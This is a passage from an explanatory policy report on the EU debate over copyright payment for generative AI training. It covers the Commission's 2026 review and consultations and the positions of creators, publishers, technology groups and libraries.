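Under the compulsory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion a year, but producing the new works costs them nearly as much. Administration costs another $243 million. Current EU law does worst because opt-outs reduce the available material without bringing in money for new works.

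Peukert calls the figures stylised illustrations, not policy advice. In the model, AI companies keep about $2.3 billion after paying royalties. By the model's formulas, the royalty takes nearly half of their sales, compared with the 5 to 7% of turnover that Voss suggested. The companies in the model can afford this because they have no running costs. Real companies have to pay for computers, electricity and staff, so the result is weak evidence of what rate a European start-up could survive.

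The ranking also depends on other assumptions. If administration is expensive, the model's best royalty can fall close to zero. The penalty for opt-outs may also be too large or small, depending on which sites opt out. Lawenda found few opt-outs overall, but many among the most popular sites.

Two of Peukert's conclusions matter for the ministers even if the amounts are wrong. The first is that users would bear most of the cost through higher prices, so European customers could end up paying a fee meant for American companies. The second is that paying for existing works does not increase their number, so the economic argument supports rewarding new work rather than the payment for past use that Parliament asked the Commission to examine. Rights holders can still argue for that payment on grounds of fairness, which the model does not measure.

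### Where companies train and release models

Peukert also reviews research comparing countries with and without copyright exceptions for data analysis. Research output, patents and new companies grew about 0.5% faster in countries with the exceptions. The research controls for factors including wealth, population and research spending. But governments that want to attract technology companies may adopt such exceptions along with many other helpful policies, which could explain some of the faster growth.

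These comparisons do not track where developers train large models. Other costs probably matter more when developers choose a location. For several well-known models, hardware made up 47 to 65% of the development cost and staff 29 to 49%. Suno trained its model in the United States, but it is an American company, so this does not show that it trained there because of European copyright law.

Companies have held back AI products in Europe before, mainly because of laws other than copyright. In 2024 Meta delayed its AI assistant over data protection, and Apple delayed several AI features over EU competition rules for large platforms. These cases make the German government's warning about access to models credible, but they do not show how strict a copyright rule would have to be before a company withheld a model.

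### What the evidence can support

It is well established that Google's summaries reduce clicks on the searches where they appear, and that demand for some freelance writing and illustration fell after generative AI arrived. There is good evidence that AI images can displace human-made ones on a marketplace. Estimates of musicians' losses, the total cost of a payment duty and the effect of copyright on where companies train models are largely projections.

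Even an accurate measure of a creator's losses does not show that training on the creator's work caused them. An illustrator who loses half her commissions to an image generator might have lost as many to one that was not trained on her pictures. Adobe, for example, says it trained the first version of its Firefly generator on licensed and public-domain images, and Firefly also competes with illustrators.

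Copies of works in AI models' output are unlikely to explain much of creators' losses either. Peukert cites an estimate that extracting the first Harry Potter novel from a language model would take at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable expertise, while a used copy of the book costs less than $2.

Weimer's argument that AI companies depend on other people's work is still a good reason to share the proceeds among all contributors, but a court could not use it to work out how much the illustrator has lost. The link between training and losses is even weaker for newspapers, because the summaries that reduce visits to their sites draw on pages from Google's search index. A fee on training alone would not pay newspapers for that use.

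## The Commission's review and the responses to the call

The Commission had been collecting views on copyright and AI for six months when the fifteen governments asked it for a bill. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*, the Commission opened a call for evidence on 13 May 2026, the day after culture ministers debated the eight-state note, and let anyone comment on its plans until 25 June.

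The call covered two projects. The first is the review that the 2019 copyright directive requires, which will end in a report. The European Commission (2026) is using an external study and a stakeholder survey for this review. The second is the "targeted initiative", which could lead to a new law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May to 25 June 2026 | Call for evidence on the review and the targeted initiative |
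| 29 July to 11 September 2026 | Call for evidence on an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors |
| 29 September to 3 November 2026 | Targeted consultation on the possible new law |
| 4 November 2026 | Commission work programme for 2027 |
| First quarter or first half of 2027 | AI strategy due |
| 2027, not confirmed | Possible bill |

AI is one of several subjects in the targeted initiative. On AI, the Commission is considering how to improve licensing and enforcement. It is also looking at piracy of live broadcasts, payments to foreign musicians, and a right for researchers to publish their own versions of papers that have appeared in journals. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) adds that the Commission asked whether rights holders can find out enough about training data.

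The call drew 432 replies, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026). The autumn consultation was more specific. In its press release of 29 September, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, the European Commission described the existing framework as solid but asked whether it needed strengthening. It invited replies from rights holders, AI providers, collecting societies, research bodies, consumer groups and national authorities, among others.

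The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has one part on licensing and enforcement for generative AI and another on AI imitations of performers. The number of replies is unknown, and the Commission does not appear to have published a summary of them.

### What the Commission told ministers and Parliament

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered the culture ministers in person in May. According to Agence Europe, she said the Commission was "very well aware" that creators struggle to control the use of their works and to get paid, and that she was "willing to consider new measures". Some ministers had wanted more, including Croatia's, who called for a "fast and targeted" revision of the law although the country had not signed the eight-state note.

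GESAC described her answer more favourably, as an acknowledgement that additional measures "are needed", and called this an important step forward. Agence Europe's version is probably closer to the Commission's position, because the Commission was just as cautious in writing. In its reply to Parliament's March resolution, it promises to "explore the need" for changes to copyright law, for measures to help rights holders and AI companies agree licences, and for ways for rights holders to get more information.

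That reply partly meets four of the five demands the ministers later made. The Commission wants rights holders to be able to earn money through licences that reflect the market value of their works, and AI providers to have lawful access to good content. It will also investigate stronger enforcement against misuse in training and in finished AI systems. But it does not mention a statutory fee or promise the bill that the ministers asked for in November.

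The Commission will also examine whether the press publishers' right has helped publishers license their articles, and whether current law can limit the harm when a chatbot's answer replaces a visit to a news site. It points to the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services, including AI, above similar services from other companies. That rule could help a competing answer engine, but it is less clear that it would help a newspaper, since Google could argue that an article and an AI summary of search results are not similar services.

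On opt-outs, the Commission mentions its study of whether a registry would be useful and technically feasible, and the EU's duties under the Berne Convention. The convention bars countries from making authors' enjoyment of copyright depend on a formality such as registration. This is presumably why the Commission describes the registry as a "complementary" way to opt out. If a photographer could opt out of AI training only by registering every picture, she could argue that the EU was breaking the convention.

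No commissioner appears to have responded publicly to the November call at the meeting on 20 November or in the two weeks after it. The Commission had closed its consultation only on 3 November, so it may not have been ready to take a position.

### Is a bill due in the first half of 2027?

There were reports that the Commission would propose a law in the first half of 2027, but its main public statements do not confirm this. The September press release refers only to possible measures, and neither it nor the reply to Parliament gives a date. The passage on AI in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises to "support creators" and "safeguard human creativity" but does not mention a copyright bill.

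The date probably comes from the call for evidence. MLex's summary of the call mentions a "possible" proposal in early 2027, and Initiative Urheberrecht expected the initiative in the first quarter. OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026), from Greece's state copyright organisation, says only that the Commission expects a possible proposal during 2027. Calls for evidence usually include an indicative date, which does not bind the Commission.

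Not all participants in the autumn consultation assumed that a bill would follow. The Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026), an invitation to museum and archive staff, said that the results "might" lead to a reform.

Some of the confusion may come from the AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors, which has a firmer date. Virkkunen told ministers it would appear in the first quarter of 2027, while Creatives Unite's *The Commission Seeks Public Views on AI Strategy For Europe's Creative Industries* (2026) gives the first half of the year. The strategy is meant to help AI complement human creativity and to stop small cultural organisations from falling behind large technology firms.

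The Commission's existing plans for the sector suggest what such a strategy might contain. They include support for small studios that use AI in virtual film production, for AI models that help people find European music and books, and for platforms that translate news into other languages. Some of this might be useful to novelists, but none of it would entitle them to payment from AI companies.

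A bill in early 2027 would also probably precede the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Like Company*. The Commission tells Parliament that the Court will decide how to interpret the mining exception "in due course". Waiting a few months for the judgment would help only if the judges answered the questions about training, and Szpunar has advised them not to.

### Who answered the November call

Public responses to the ministers' call came mainly from collecting societies. Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, described the call as a significant step and wrote that Europe was finally making progress with legislation against the "theft" of protected content by AI, according to Schlinger. He also thanked Weimer for leading the initiative. GESAC called the ministers' joint statement a strong signal and saw it as a sign of growing recognition that creators need legislation to secure their rights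 and pay.

Holzmüller's wording is premature, because there was no legislation yet. Calling the copying "theft" also presupposes that it was unlawful, which is still disputed. GEMA has won two cases in Munich, but if the text and data mining exception covers training, some of the copying he describes was lawful.

French rights holders lobbied their government before the meeting to join the call. No association of press publishers or film producers, AI company or European start-up seems to have published a response to the call. Several of these groups had already explained their views to the Commission or in public. The positions described below all predate the call, so they show what each group wants from a new law, not what it thinks of the ministers' request.

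### Creators and publishers

In its June submission, GESAC (2026) called a dedicated EU law "the only effective means" of addressing the problems generative AI causes for authors. IMPF (2026), which represents independent music publishers, took a somewhat milder position: it considered the existing framework a sound foundation that now needed "targeted legislative reinforcement". Both positions are compatible with the ministers' call, which did not say how much of the law should change.

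Initiative Urheberrecht represents 44 German organisations with more than 140,000 authors and performers. It asked the Commission for payment for both training and output, a clearer boundary between the research exception and the general mining exception, transparency that authors can act on, and separate protection against AI imitations of performers.

It also wants authors to keep an individual opt-out, and objects to replacing it with something like extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society's licence also covers authors who never joined the society. GESAC recommends this kind of licensing for research. The two organisations are discussing different uses, so they do not directly contradict each other. But authors and collecting societies could easily disagree about who should decide whether a novel is available for AI.

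Initiative Urheberrecht's position is not entirely settled. It has called elsewhere for an opt-in system, which would make an opt-out unnecessary, so it may regard an opt-out combined with payment as second-best. It also cites the LAION and OpenAI rulings as evidence that German courts are not converging. This argument is weaker than it seems because the LAION case was about downloading pictures, while the OpenAI case was about lyrics inside a finished model.

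News Media Europe (2026), which represents news publishers through associations from thirteen countries, argued that Europe's AI ambitions depend on reliable journalism. Besides AI and the research exception, it commented on payments for recorded music, possibly because some media groups own radio stations that have to make these payments. Its members may therefore want AI companies to pay more for articles without having to pay more for music.

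### Technology companies and consumers

ITIF, an American technology think tank, submitted a detailed argument to the Commission against a broad new law. It wants lawmakers to keep the rules on training and output separate. But it calls transparency about training data "a proportionate middle ground" and supports a specific remedy for imitations of performers. ITIF is not an AI company, and its submission does not show what European start-ups would accept.

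Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, defended the mining exception as a "foundational pillar". It cited an Italian law of September 2025 that permits copying for text and data mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI", under the conditions of the existing exceptions. It takes the law as confirmation that these exceptions already apply to generative AI.

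The Italian law shows that at least one government read the 2019 directive that way, but a national parliament cannot decide what an EU directive means. The law's wording is also ambiguous, because mining "through" an AI model could mean using a finished model to analyse texts rather than copying texts to build one.

### Libraries and researchers

Libraries and researchers want wider copyright exceptions and worry that lawmakers will restrict the ones they have. COMMUNIA (2026) reports that researchers, heritage institutions and developers of public-interest AI still face obstacles because research exceptions differ between countries. Creative Commons asks for one mandatory research exception for the whole EU that contracts and technical locks could not override. The exception would also allow partnerships with companies.

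*Choose Europe* (Wyber, 2026), written for a libraries' campaign, compares the EU with other countries. Researchers in countries including Japan, Singapore and the United States can share the material used in a machine-learning project so that colleagues can check the results, but in the EU this may infringe the right of making available. Researchers in the EU who encounter a technical lock can ask a court or an authority to have it removed, but the procedure is so slow that few do, and most choose to study less material instead.

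Some of Wyber's comparisons are too harsh on EU law. Wyber says that the EU excludes commercial partners from text and data mining, but the research exception leaves room for them. Wyber also says that institutions are unprotected against unfair contract terms, but the same exception overrides terms that forbid mining. The complaint about contracts is more justified for other uses, such as supplying copies to a library in another country.

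GESAC opposes most of these requests and told the Commission not to extend any exception to new uses. Initiative Urheberrecht wants the research exception clarified because LAION relied on it to build a dataset that commercial developers then used. A narrower definition of research could prevent this, but it could also affect universities that publish datasets without any company's involvement. Lawmakers could limit that risk by restricting how companies use research data rather than what universities may collect.

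### The general case for a new law

*A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post from May 2026, makes a more independent case for legislation. It argues that the opt-out was meant to give rights holders a basis for negotiating with developers but has failed. There is still no common technical standard, and most of the developers that train on European content are outside the EU.

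During the dispute over the 2019 directive, rights holders complained of a "value gap" between what platforms earned from their works and what they paid for them. The post expresses scepticism about that complaint, but describes the gap as "real" in the case of AI and legislation as justified.

It also warns the Commission against treating training and retrieval as one problem. When a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, the provider can record which article it used, and the publisher can block access or charge for it. In training, each work is one among billions, and its effect is too small to price. The post therefore recommends licences for retrieval and something closer to a levy for training. Mediation between a publisher and a developer, one of the Commission's options, would make sense for retrieval but not for training.

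This distinction is useful, but the post overstates it by calling individual licences for training unworkable. HarperCollins sold such licences for some of its books, and record companies have made deals with companies that make AI music generators. Individual licences are unworkable, however, for a novelist without a large catalogue.

The Commission's reply to Parliament mentions retrieval separately, as a threat to news media. The autumn questionnaire puts licensing and enforcement for all generative AI under one heading, but individual questions may distinguish retrieval from training. If the bill does not distinguish them, it could offer newspapers a levy designed for training when they most need payment for retrieval.

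### Legal certainty

Opponents of a new law can argue that if the procedure again took close to five years, developers would have to build several generations of models without knowing which rules would apply. Euroconsumers considers the current rules effective and wants no "restrictive rollbacks".

Supporters reply that the law is already uncertain. NOPA (2026) is a creators' organisation in Norway, which is not an EU member but adopts much of the EU's copyright law. It argues that prompt legislation is needed to "restore legal certainty". NOPA has a good point, since courts have not settled whether the exception covers training or when a model contains a copy, and an answer in the LAION case could take until 2029.

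But a new law might not be clear, as people still disagree about what the 2019 directive means by an "appropriate" opt-out. The uncertainty would also depend on the kind of bill. A fee that applied only to future use would not change the legal status of a developer's existing datasets. If lawmakers proposed to narrow the exception, the developer would be unsure whether it could still use those datasets in five years.

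### Competitiveness

ITIF and the German internet association eco both argue that stricter copyright rules would weaken AI development in Europe. The Commission has reason to take this seriously, because reducing regulation is one of its priorities. According to its work programme, it has proposed twelve packages to simplify EU law, and these and other measures could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs. A duty to document every protected work in a dataset would conflict with that priority.

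Rights holders can answer that they are European businesses too. IMPF describes independent music publishers as a growing part of the economy and attributes that growth partly to strong copyright. If payment depends on selling AI services in the EU, a developer could not avoid paying by moving its training elsewhere.

Neither side has good evidence on the size of the effect. The Commission's simplification policy is a better argument against complicated duties than against payment, because a flat fee can be expensive but require little paperwork. Some governments would prefer to enforce the AI Act's existing duties first, which would cost companies less but would not get authors paid.

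### Reopening the 2019 directive

Many people in Brussels do not want to repeat the dispute over the 2019 directive, so the Commission has chosen to propose a separate law. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Copyright* that the Commission chose this targeted initiative to avoid reopening a text adopted after a fierce political battle. The Wolters Kluwer post likewise says that the review is not expected to lead to a new version of the directive "at this stage".

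A separate law would make it harder to revive the argument about platforms, partly because Parliament's rules require amendments to relate to the text they would change. It would still have to deal with the mining exception if payment depended on whether an author had opted out. Virkkunen also told ministers in May that the Commission was looking at the rules on online content-sharing, which caused much of the conflict in 2019. If the review found serious faults in those rules, some governments would want to correct them as well.

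The targeted initiative has a similar weakness. The Wolters Kluwer post compares it to a Christmas tree because it combines AI with live sport, music payments and scientific publishing. A government that agreed with the AI rules might still vote against the bill over its research provisions. Limiting the bill to AI would give opponents fewer reasons to reject it, but it would also give the Commission fewer benefits to offer in return for votes.

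### Relations with the United States

A payment requirement that fell mainly on American companies could provoke tariffs. ITIF raises the effects on transatlantic AI in its submission. Supporters can reply that a fee would apply equally to Mistral and OpenAI, and that American authors might share in the money. The Commission writes in its work programme that the EU "must retain the ability to forge its own path", but does not apply this to copyright.

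Equal treatment is a good legal argument, but it may not prevent a political dispute.

The music provisions could make matters worse. When bars and radio stations in the EU play recorded music, performers and producers are entitled to payment. After the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Ireland could not exclude foreign performers, the Commission began considering "material reciprocity", which would let the EU pay foreign musicians only if their own countries pay European ones. American radio stations do not have to pay performers for broadcasting their records, so American musicians could lose their European income from such broadcasts. A single bill could then cost both American technology companies and American musicians money, and unite against it two groups that usually disagree about AI. The Commission could avoid this by proposing the music rules separately.
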